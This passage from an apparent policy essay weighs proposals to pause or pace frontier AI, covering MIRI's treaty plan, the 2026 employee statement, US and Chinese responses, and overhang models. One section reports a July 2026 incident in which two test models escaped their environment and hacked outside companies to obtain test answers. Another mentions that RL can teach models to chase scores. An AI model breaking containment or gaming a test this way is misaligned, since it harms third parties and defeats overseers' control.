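The paper therefore proposes building up to it in stages, and notes that most arms control has developed this way. Arms control has also been slow. Manheim pointed out in reply to Shah that climate treaties take a decade or more to convene, and that nuclear arms talks between two countries take years to begin and another three or four to finish. A staged approach is easier to start than a full treaty, but MIRI also thinks superintelligence may be only a few years away.

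### Whether public pressure helps

MIRI decided in 2024 to make its demand bluntly and in public. Shah had already argued against building public pressure for a pause. He approved of persuading staff at AI companies and briefing policymakers, and thought both were working. He wrote that a mass campaign would probably fail because it is very hard to reach a large share of the public. If it succeeded, governments and companies would do more, which he called a huge advantage, but he expected them to do the wrong things.

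Shah thought that a company under public pressure would put its effort into safety work that looks good. In the extreme case, compliance and public relations departments might replace its safety teams. Alignment research seemed especially vulnerable to him because the best of it is technical and hard to explain. He also believed that the companies did the best alignment research. He works for one of them, so he sees this work up close but also has a stake in the question.

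He thought politicians would face a similar temptation. He imagined the public turning against reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Governments might then burden it with rules, and companies might switch to having AI systems improve themselves, which he considered much more dangerous. He also feared that public attention would make the subject too controversial for legislators to act on, when they might otherwise have done so quietly.

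Shah knew that in campaigns one group sometimes makes a blunt demand and another uses the pressure to get a more careful policy. He thought this works when the right policy is fairly clear, which he did not believe was true of alignment. He accepted, though, that any public campaign would have to ask for some kind of pause, because anything else needed too much explanation.

Events in 2026 support part of this worry. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, reported that AI had become a major issue in the American elections, but the voters they described were objecting to data centres that take up farmland, use water and raise electricity bills. President Donald Trump responded to those complaints by promising that the companies would "work to make the community happy" where they built, according to Mint's *Trump's AI game plan* (2026). Companies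 can do that without making their models any safer. Candidates from both parties have been distancing themselves from data centres, so Shah's fear of political deadlock looks less well founded so far, at least on that issue.

### The quarrel over candour

In October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, who were campaigning for a stop, turned the dispute about tactics into one about honesty. They wrote that they kept meeting people in AI safety who privately wanted progress towards AGI to stop but thought this infeasible, and so promoted milder measures while keeping quiet about their real view. Leahy and Alfour called this lying because it predictably leads others to believe something false. Their newest example was responsible scaling policies (RSPs).

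They also described the practical harm. When they asked politicians and investors to support a stop, they were told that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them and thought scaling could continue in an acceptable way. They said Amodei had used the RSP to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. This is Bensinger's argument with an accusation added, since people who keep quiet about a policy because it lacks support help keep that support low.

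The most popular reply was that backing a second-best policy is not a lie. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they do not deny preferring $20. Another reader asked whether most people at the AI companies and at Open Philanthropy believed that progress should stop. If they did not, they were being accused of deceit over an ordinary disagreement.

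The charge also fit Christiano poorly, though Leahy and Gabe singled him out and called his silence the loudest. A commenter pointed out that Christiano had spoken publicly on the same forum that day. Christiano wrote in his essay that an immediate pause would be the safest course in an ideal world, and Karnofsky publicly wished for one the same month.

The complaint was stronger when a third reader applied it to company executives. In May 2023 a United States senator asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about his earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman talked about jobs. When pressed for his worst fear, he said the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". The reader thought this left out Altman's real fear, and noted that Amodei hadn't given the Senate his own estimate of the risk either.

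Commenters on Christiano's essay had a calmer version of the argument. One wanted Christiano's statement about an ideal pause "shouted from the rooftops", because the public would otherwise take "responsible scaling" to mean that continuing was perfectly safe. A defender of RSPs agreed that a good enough pause would solve the problem, but objected that many causes had suffered from a kind of purity test, in which scientists must endorse the most extreme policy because it would work if they could simply impose it. He compared this to making climate scientists call for an end to capitalism.

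Other participants replied that nobody had to endorse anything, because an expert can say in one statement that a halt would solve the problem and that another policy is more likely to succeed. The defender thought this was too much nuance for the public. One of his critics then asked only that every detailed policy document include the point, so that everyone with influence would know that a halt was the ideal and that the main doubt was whether anyone could achieve it.

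One commenter drew a distinction missing from the dispute, between two reasons for not supporting a pause. A person may think a pause would be better than the policy they are promoting but is unlikely to happen, or they may expect any real pause to be carried out badly and do harm. The campaigners, as this commenter understood them, objected only to people who kept quiet for the first reason.

Some people in the conditional-scaling camp doubt that a halt is achievable, some doubt that it would help, and some have both doubts. Christiano thought a lasting global pause would be good but was unlikely. He thought a pause on large training runs in the West alone would have ambiguous effects, so he was not hiding support for one. Amodei's remark in 2025 was mostly about whether a halt is achievable. When an influential person says only that stopping is impossible, listeners don't learn whether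 that person would want to stop if it were possible, which is what Bensinger had asked people to say.

### The warning of July 2026

Christiano had expected clearer evidence of danger to make stronger policy possible. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident that gave some idea of how this works. Two of its models escaped from a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios, they also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

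Opinion inside the industry moved quickly. Axios reported that Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. He later said the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare. One week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier".

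The incident was not the only cause. On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic had become the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, after reporting that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code. The employees' statement was about AI systems taking over AI research and did not mention the break-ins. But many of the people who build these systems had just seen a model do serious harm that nobody had asked for, and they were more willing to sign a statement.

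### What the employees asked for

The statement had 1,224 signatures soon after it appeared on 28 July, and Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories warned that the world's leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They saw a real risk that progress would then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, and said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Their one request was that the United States government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

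They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later but did not want a pause now. That ability is close to MIRI's "off switch" but far from a halt.

The list included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. According to an early count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Although these shares are small, the seniority of some signatories makes the list more significant.

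In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attributed the number of signatories to the letter's careful wording. The drafters distinguished preparing to act from acting, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and did not spell out the danger of extinction. This allowed people who disagreed about nearly everything else to sign. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI signatory said he did not favour stopping and would fight to prevent any pause from becoming permanent.

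Nate Soares of MIRI went through the statement clause by clause. He was glad it existed and called it progress, but thought it far from candid. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% or a more than 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that the signatories had reduced this to the remark that a good future "is not guaranteed". He also saw little use in "security measures" against machines that were improving themselves. He would have asked for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

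Mowshowitz preferred Soares's sentence on its merits, but thought that far fewer people would have signed a text with the word "stop" in it. If he is right, the episode supports the conditional-scaling camp's view of how to build a coalition. It also gives Bensinger some support, because more than a thousand people inside the companies were willing to say publicly that the race might need slowing, and several said much more than the joint text once they could sign alongside their colleagues. Members of the public had shown a similar willingness by signing the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement. It has more than four times as many signatures as the institute's 2023 letter, although a ban on superintelligence with no end date is a far larger demand than a six-month pause. But signing takes little effort, and neither list is a representative sample.

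### Washington's answer

The government the employees appealed to had already acted on AI, though not in the way they wanted. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Trump planned an executive order on powerful models, then called it off hours before the ceremony on 21 May. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). Two weeks later he signed a reduced version. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described it as a voluntary programme in which the government tests new models 30 days before their release, instead of the 90 days in the earlier draft.

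Over the same summer, however, the administration restricted particular models. Nolan reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another after officials examined its capabilities. These measures limited who could use finished models and did not stop anyone from training new ones. But they show that a government that dislikes regulation will hold up a very valuable product when it sees a specific danger to national security. That is more consistent with Christiano's view of how political will develops than with MIRI's hope that leaders will act on a general argument about extinction.

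The July warning did not persuade Trump to support a slowdown. On 12 September Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed. Trump responded the next day by accepting the need for some guardrails but blaming the alarm on "negative forces" who were raising "things that won't happen", Superville and Tang reported. He added that "whoever wins with AI wins". At the end of the month, according to Mint, he said he would never stifle the technology and that the companies should largely regulate themselves.

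Trump gave two reasons, and they have different implications for MIRI's claim that political will follows understanding. If he mainly thinks the catastrophe won't happen, better evidence might change his mind. If he mainly fears losing to China, a stronger belief in the power of AI could make him even less willing to stop, unless he also came to believe that winning the race would not protect the winner from the catastrophe. MIRI needs to persuade him that winning would not offer that protection. The July incident did little to show this, since break-ins at other companies look like a problem that better security could fix.

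Trump's position also makes things difficult for people with more modest aims. The employees had tried to ask for something a reluctant government could grant, but two months later Trump was still telling the companies to regulate themselves. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter asking the frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves that third parties could verify, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that Congress was divided and that neither significant safety legislation nor global cooperation was likely before a major incident; the July incident apparently was not major enough to bring about either.

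The argument for compromise depends on moderate requests succeeding where radical ones fail, but in Washington in 2026 the moderates got only a voluntary testing programme. None of this shows that a halt is as achievable as a milder policy.

### Beijing's answer, and the first talks

Chinese officials reacted angrily to Amodei's call for a global slowdown, mostly because he paired it with continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would even look like if the United States kept restricting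 China's access to computing power.

These reactions are weak evidence about whether China would accept a halt that bound both countries equally, because nobody had offered one. MIRI's draft would make China a joint leader of the agreement and reserve the chip embargo for countries outside it. China's government has also expressed some worry about AI. The head of its Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. At the White House on 24 September, President Xi Jinping said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to the Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Before the meeting, Trump had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", meaning free of new limits, and claimed that China's position was the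 same.

The summit did produce a small agreement, under which the two governments would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also said he was not looking to open up American work to China, because the leader in a race doesn't do that. In November his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

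Two governments that expect to keep competing were able to agree on a hotline and an exchange of testing methods, which resemble the early confidence-building steps in MIRI's staged plan. The plan's early steps also include tracking AI chips and warning the other side of large training runs, but Bessent mentioned neither.

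## Whether progress would rebound after a stop (the overhang objection)

If governments agreed to stop large training runs, chipmakers could still make chips and researchers could still look for better methods. Both would add to the overhang that developers could use when the stop ended. Hardware overhang comes from chips that are faster, cheaper or more numerous than the ones developers last trained on. Algorithmic overhang comes from methods that nobody has yet tried in a large model.

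A critic of short pauses, apparently David Manheim, explained algorithmic overhang in the discussion under *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*. He thought AI had advanced mostly because companies combined separate improvements in very large models. During a six-month pause, they could work on the improvements one by one, then combine them in the first large model they trained afterwards. If they knew the end date, they would also keep building data centres and preparing data. He expected them to invest less if a regulator might refuse to approve the next model, since the money could be wasted.

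People who expect a rebound may mean only that AI would catch up with its old trend. Soon after a two-year ban ended, models would jump to about where they would have been without it. Or they may mean that AI would overshoot the trend and end up further along than if nobody had paused. If AI only caught up, the world would still have had two years without more dangerous models, but people would then have little time to study each level of ability before the next arrived. If AI overshot the trend, the pause would have brought the danger forward.

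In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Paul Christiano worried that if the West paused large training runs but not the development of new hardware, growth could be faster later, as developers caught up using the additional hardware. Holden Karnofsky went further in *We're Not Ready*, arguing that a temporary ban might end in "extraordinarily fast progress, much faster than the default" if it did not cover chips, algorithms and improvements to finished models. He also warned that developers might find a way of scaling outside the ban, governments might accept safeguards that looked good but were not enough, or the public might decide that the campaigners had "cried wolf". He expected a more intense international race as well, which could push progress past where it would have been without the ban if it attracted money that AI would not otherwise have had.

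Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who is optimistic about alignment and opposed any pause, relied most heavily on hardware. She assumed that any realistic pause would leave chip development alone, because graphics chips have so many other uses. The computing power a dollar buys had been doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in a ten-year pause and 256-fold in a twenty-year one. She believed almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps in ability, after which developers may get only one attempt at alignment. When each system is only a little stronger than the last, they can correct their mistakes and use systems they have already tested to help align the next one.

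### How much a two-year ban would store up

Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years. Each year, the compute available for a single run grows fourfold, and better methods make each operation as useful as three were the year before. Effective compute, the product of the two, therefore grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold a year. When the ban ends, a developer could train a model with 12² = 144 times the effective compute of the last one trained before the ban.

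Without the ban, developers would have made the same 144-fold increase over the same two years, with several models in between. The jump after the ban therefore only returns AI to its old trend, and overshooting that trend would require another cause. One defender of the overhang argument conceded this, writing that a world with a pause always has less potential progress than a world without one.

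The jump depends heavily on what the ban leaves out:

| What happens during the two years | Jump if methods improve threefold a year | Jump if methods improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for one run grows fourfold a year and research continues | 144-fold | 576-fold |
| The budget for one run stays level, so its compute grows 1.3-fold a year, and research continues | 15-fold | 61-fold |
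| Governments freeze compute but not research | 9-fold | 36-fold |
| Governments freeze research but not compute | 16-fold | 16-fold |
| Governments freeze both | None | None |

The 1.3-fold figure is the research group Epoch AI's estimate of yearly growth in training performance per dollar, as cited in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Most of the fourfold growth in the top row must therefore come from companies spending more, and they might stop increasing their spending if they could not train larger models. But if the ban let them run existing models for paying customers, they would still have a reason to buy chips, and could switch those chips to training later.

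Governments could also spread the jump out. Christiano suggested limiting how fast the effective compute of frontier models may grow, so that society would face a more gradual change. If a government capped growth at twelvefold a year after the two-year ban, AI would stay two years behind its old trend for as long as the cap lasted. Belrose doubted that politicians would follow a carefully designed schedule. She also pointed out that the hardware developers may legally use would still improve faster during a gradual exit than it would have without a pause.

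### Whether other technologies rebounded

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, the research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which something external, such as a war or a law, interrupted a technology's steady progress, and better inputs then quickly brought it back to its earlier trend. The group found no good examples in several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from 21 of its own case studies and a database with 135 entries.

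The land speed record came closest to rebounding after a pause. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, because the Second World War diverted industry, and it rose little until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, and private buyers could get the engines after about 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and the record rose extremely fast for two years, then stalled again just short of the old trend. Few people spend much on land speed records, so developers of a more important technology might have adopted jet engines sooner and improved it more smoothly.

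Optical cables look more like an overhang on a graph, because progress paused and then fully returned to trend. But the pause was technical, because engineers had to make three changes at once before the next generation of cables would work. Prohibition in the United States is closer to a policy that stops a technology and then lets it resume. Between 1920 and 1933, American manufacturing improved a great deal, and other countries kept producing alcohol. AI Impacts could not find usable prices, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

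AI Impacts also considered nuclear power, where reactors were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of lighter regulation hope for a tenfold fall in cost, which would bring back 1960s prices. They do not expect costs to fall to the level the old trend would have reached by now, about a million times lower.

AI Impacts suggested several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, because the coalition that passed it still exists and the industry that opposes it has become poorer. A ban also drives away investors and later skilled workers, who take longer to return. Finally, a ban reduces demand for the technology's inputs. Racing cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, but AI is a major market for advanced chips, so chipmakers would probably make less progress if AI development stopped.

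A reader discussing this search proposed the naval treaties between the world wars as a counterexample. The Washington treaty of 1922 almost ended battleship construction. Aircraft kept improving while the limits held, and after the treaties collapsed, the United States built warships extremely fast. By the reader's count, which gave small aircraft carriers less weight than large ones, the American carrier fleet was about eight times larger in 1945 than before the war.

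The researcher who had done the search then looked at naval tonnage and found a possible overhang for the American fleet and perhaps the Italian one, but not for any other great power. The data were poor, with errors of about a factor of ten in places. Another participant objected that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and would not have had thirty of them in 1945 in a world with neither the treaties nor the war. The treaties are better evidence of how countries get around limits. The United States got more performance out of each permitted ton, Britain used a loophole, Italy lied about the weight of its ships, and Japan withdrew from the treaties.

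The search is a good reason not to assume a rebound, but a weaker reason to rule one out for AI. Most of the graphs show technologies that nobody stopped from outside. One reader also objected to AI Impacts that most technologies are held back by the difficulty of the research, whereas AI may be held back by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. AI Impacts still thought an overhang plausible enough to worry about. It also pointed out that bans can outlast their end dates, which makes it harder to promise opponents that a pause will be short.

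### Why MIRI wants to restrict research

MIRI mainly replies that it is not asking for the kind of pause that produces a large jump. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research and better chips as well as training, and sets no date on which everyone could start again. Its halt would therefore be close to the bottom row of the table.

Some overhang would still build up. Member countries could keep making existing types of chip under supervision, so the number of chips could grow. Permitted research could add to the overhang too. Rob Bensinger of MIRI expects that if anyone solves alignment, some of the work will also show how to make models more capable. In the long run, he would not automatically allow all alignment research, and would want to know how much each line of work helps capabilities.

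Restricting research is probably the most intrusive part of MIRI's plan, because it limits what scientists may study, not only what companies may build. MIRI wants it because a limit on compute gets weaker every year as training methods improve. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the most the draft allows, to match a 10^26 FLOP run with today's methods, methods must become 100 times more efficient. That takes about 4.2 years if efficiency triples every year, or about 2.6 years if it grows sixfold. A run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no permission, would match it in about 8.4 or 5.1 years. Scher and colleagues note that methods will also improve before any agreement takes effect, so a model trained at the ceiling may by then be much more capable than one trained there today.

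Threefold a year was the usual estimate when MIRI wrote the draft, and Rohin Shah had assumed roughly the same in 2023. The sixfold estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and Shah is one of its authors. They used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, *C*. They then assumed that

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute, *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b*, a developer can reach the same capability with *F* divided by e^(Δ*b*/*k*). To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, developers needed about one-sixth as much compute each year for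 the same result.

This estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had only three families of Meta models to work with, each containing four models. Their central estimates for the three families were fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold a year, and they could not explain why the last was so high. Allowing for statistical error, the range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. At fiftyfold, a 10^24 run would match today's 10^26 in 14 months. The researchers also assumed that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which they did not have enough data to test. On their central estimate, capability would still rise by about 0.3 points a year through better methods if training compute stopped growing, compared with 0.55 if it kept growing, so a freeze on compute alone would remove less than half of the usual yearly progress.

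More recent figures suggest that a limit on compute would weaken sooner. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them much less. A 10^24 FLOP run would therefore have to close a gap of less than a hundredfold to match most of them.

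Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who had proposed a shared speed limit based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Kaplan objected that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and an automatic procedure strengthens what works, can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss but scored only 137. Pachocki's limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

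The same objection applies to any pause that covers only the first stage of training. Kaplan warned that such a limit could push developers to rely even more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to chase scores or behave in misaligned ways. MIRI's draft avoids part of this problem because it also limits further training of existing models.

METR found signs that AI progress has sped up. Anthropic let METR researchers examine internal data and interview staff, and they concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, and quotes its judgement that AI systems doing AI research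 probably caused most of the increase. A METR researcher, speaking personally, said that gains in compute efficiency appeared to be a very large part of it, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Nobody has yet used these findings to calculate a new yearly rate of efficiency gains. If that rate had also doubled, so that efficiency rose sixfold every six months instead of every year, a 10^24 run would match a 10^26 run in about 15 months.

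A limit on compute might still hold back research if researchers needed large experiments to find better methods. Peter Barnett, who helped write MIRI's draft agreement, tested this by listing 36 innovations that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek had used to train two leading open models, and estimating the compute used in each innovation's original paper. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have blocked only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. The transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine, which is one 250th of what MIRI's draft would let anyone use without permission.

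Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would probably need to combine them with other measures, such as laws on research. His count leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the unpublished work of the leading companies, so the research may have needed more compute than he counted. But researchers under a cap would learn to use less compute. The compute used to develop new methods has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, and excluding innovations that need almost none, the typical innovation in 2028 would need around 10^24 FLOP. Caps might therefore slow research more in future than they would have in the past.

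His result supports MIRI's demand for research limits but also shows how hard they would be to enforce. If a few people with eight chips can make a useful discovery, inspectors cannot rely on finding large data centres. METR's finding adds to the difficulty, because MIRI assumes in its draft that running existing models is fairly harmless. A halt that began now would have to stop people from having permitted models do forbidden research.

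### How an overhang could undermine a treaty before it ends

An overhang can also cause trouble during a halt, because unused compute makes cheating faster. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled this as a test for agreements such as "Plan A", a proposed five-year pause by the United States and China. Gan assumed that one country leads the other by six months.

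In the simplest version of the model, the leader stops and the follower does not. Each month the follower gains an amount *a* from its own research and closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap by learning from the leader. If the gap starts at *G*, the follower draws level after

*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months.

Learning from the leader gets slower as less remains to learn, so catching up takes longer than the original six months. Gan chose his numbers so that it takes 12 months.

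Both countries then stop under a treaty, but their stocks of compute keep doubling every six months. The gap between their models does not change. Gan assumed that four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so if the follower starts cheating 12 months into the pause, it catches up in 8.6 months instead of 12. If it starts after 24 months, it catches up in 5.7. The leader therefore has less time to discover the cheating and respond.

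More evenly matched countries would have even less time. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and learned nothing from the leader, it would catch up in 12 log₂(1 + 0.293 × 2^(−*d*/12)) months, where *d* is the number of months since the pause began. That is 4.4 months at the start of the pause, 2.4 after a year and 1.2 after two years.

Gan then asked when both countries would still choose to comply. As the time to respond gets shorter, they need more monitoring to deter cheating, and neither will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the treaty. Under his main assumptions, the treaty works only while catching up takes at least 6.9 months, which it does until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the treaty can last until month 31.8, near the end of the planned 36-month pause. If it costs twice as much, the treaty cannot work even at the start. If compute doubles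 every three months instead of six, the treaty can last only until month 10.9.

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan wrote that he had no evidence to guide the values he gave to survival and strategic control. He took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that a country suffers a decisive loss as soon as its rival overtakes its frozen models. But in one of his simulations, the follower overtakes the leader, and the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first.

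The direction of the result is more useful than the dates. In Gan's equations, catch-up gets faster only because compute keeps growing, so a treaty that froze the total stock of compute would leave the leader its full 12 months. This gives MIRI another reason to include chips and is a problem for any long pause that leaves them out. It also shows a weakness in MIRI's draft, because allowing more chips for everyday use would gradually shorten the time to respond, even if every chip were in a monitored building.

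Gan's model can also be used against the overhang objection. Compute keeps growing during a pause in the model, so development is faster afterwards, but pausing still reduces the risk. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If they pause together and continue safety research, it falls to 27% after a 12-month pause and 7% after a 24-month pause. These figures assume that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other's programme. If both countries carry on until they finish, the risk is 79% with a 24-month pause, compared with 99% for a race.

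The pauses do so well partly because of Gan's assumptions about safety research. In the model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds, even without stronger models to study. The danger from training new models also depends on how much capability increases and how much safety knowledge exists, not directly on how quickly capability increases. Belrose would reject both assumptions. She expected alignment research to stagnate without stronger models, and she thought speed itself was the main danger.

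### Whether a jump matters if alignment would fail anyway

Bensinger had a different reply to people who feared that AI progress would jump after a short pause. He thought humanity would almost certainly lose if smarter-than-human AI was only three years away. He agreed that a jump would make alignment harder, but he saw no prospect of anyone solving it in three years, whether progress was smooth or sudden. He was therefore willing to make that hopeless task slightly harder to improve the chances of a global pause lasting decades, which he thought might work.

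His critic answered that this makes sense only for someone nearly certain of doom. If people have a 50% chance of controlling AI given three years of normal progress, but only a 10% chance given a two-year pause followed by 18 months of rapid progress, the pause is a terrible choice. If the chance of failure is 99.95% without the pause and 99.99% with it, the six extra months of life may well be worth the added risk. But the critic did not understand how anyone could be that confident about the future, and said the best forecasters tend to laugh at such claims.

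The critic's comparison leaves out the main thing Bensinger wanted from a short pause, the chance that it would lead to a lasting one. Let *p* be the chance that alignment succeeds with smooth progress, *q* the chance that it succeeds after a pause and a jump, and *r* the chance that the pause turns into a lasting halt. If such a halt counts as a success, the pause is the better choice when

*r* > (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*).

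With the critic's 50% and 10%, *r* would have to exceed 44%, which is a lot to expect of a temporary pause. With near-certain doom, 0.04% would be enough. In both examples, the jump cuts the chance of success to a fifth. If the same reduction applies for someone who gives alignment a 10% chance, *r* needs to exceed only about 8%. Bensinger's argument therefore requires a good deal of pessimism, but not near-certainty. Karnofsky's estimate of the risk ran from 10% to 90%. With the same reduction, *r* would have to exceed 88% if the risk is 10%, and 8% if it is 90%.

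The critic also thought *r* was low, because a pause would slow the progress that produces evidence for extending the pause. If the evidence came from the jump itself, he thought governments would probably respond too late, because they take years to act when they have no plan ready.

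## Whether stopping would hand the lead to less careful developers

Any developer who keeps working during a pause gains on those who stop. Researchers who favor scaling under conditions fear that the least cautious developers would keep working and might build superintelligence first. The strength of this objection depends on whether one company stops, all the companies in one country stop, or everyone stops except a few cheats. MIRI asks for a worldwide halt, but a campaign for that could end with only one company or country stopping.

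### If one company stops

In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky worried that regulation might have so many loopholes that compliance would be effectively voluntary. The people most concerned about the risks might then leave AI development entirely while the less concerned raced ahead, and protective measures would fall even further behind capabilities. He thought a campaign that won no regulation at all could have the same effect.

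Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, extends this reasoning to whole companies. It discusses recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design and build its own successor. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote it, thought an effective slowdown would probably be good for the world, but that everyone could end up less safe if a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up. They wrote that a single company could stop immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was in front and would not start the wider deliberation they thought the world lacked.

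Some evidence suggests that a month's lead matters more than it used to. The length of the tasks that models can reliably complete had been doubling about every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven. At the older rate, a developer with a six-month lead had models that could handle tasks 1.8 times as long as its rival's could, and at the newer rate the ratio is 2.8. Anthropic's typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, a company that falls behind may find it harder to catch up.

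Anthropic had a commercial interest in the question. Three days before the statement, it had confidentially filed to go public, after investors valued it at $965 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns of risks* (2026). *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a centre at Fudan University in China, drew attention to the timing. People in the industry and the White House had already said that the company's warnings were a strategy for slowing its rivals, according to Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). A company near the front gains from a rule that stops everyone from advancing, but that doesn't make its argument about stopping alone wrong.

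In a 2026 essay on what he calls capability restraint, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes two ways a developer can stop alone. A developer that is well ahead can "burn" its lead, slowing down to work on safety for as long as it stays in front. Or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. It might drop out because it refuses to be the one that risks destroying humanity, even if somebody else will, or because it wants to act as it hopes everyone in its position would. A company that drops out can still do safety research and share the results with everybody, but whoever stays in the race remains just as dangerous.

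No company has much of a lead to use up during a pause. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index. The best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record on 31 March 2025 by about two points, less than two months' progress at that rate, and OpenAI's o3 overtook it 16 days later. Another calculation from the same index compared companies with the trend of the best models since April 2024. OpenAI ranged from 1.6 months ahead of that trend to 5.7 months behind it, Google DeepMind from 0.6 months ahead to 7.2 behind, and xAI from 1 to 11.5 months behind.

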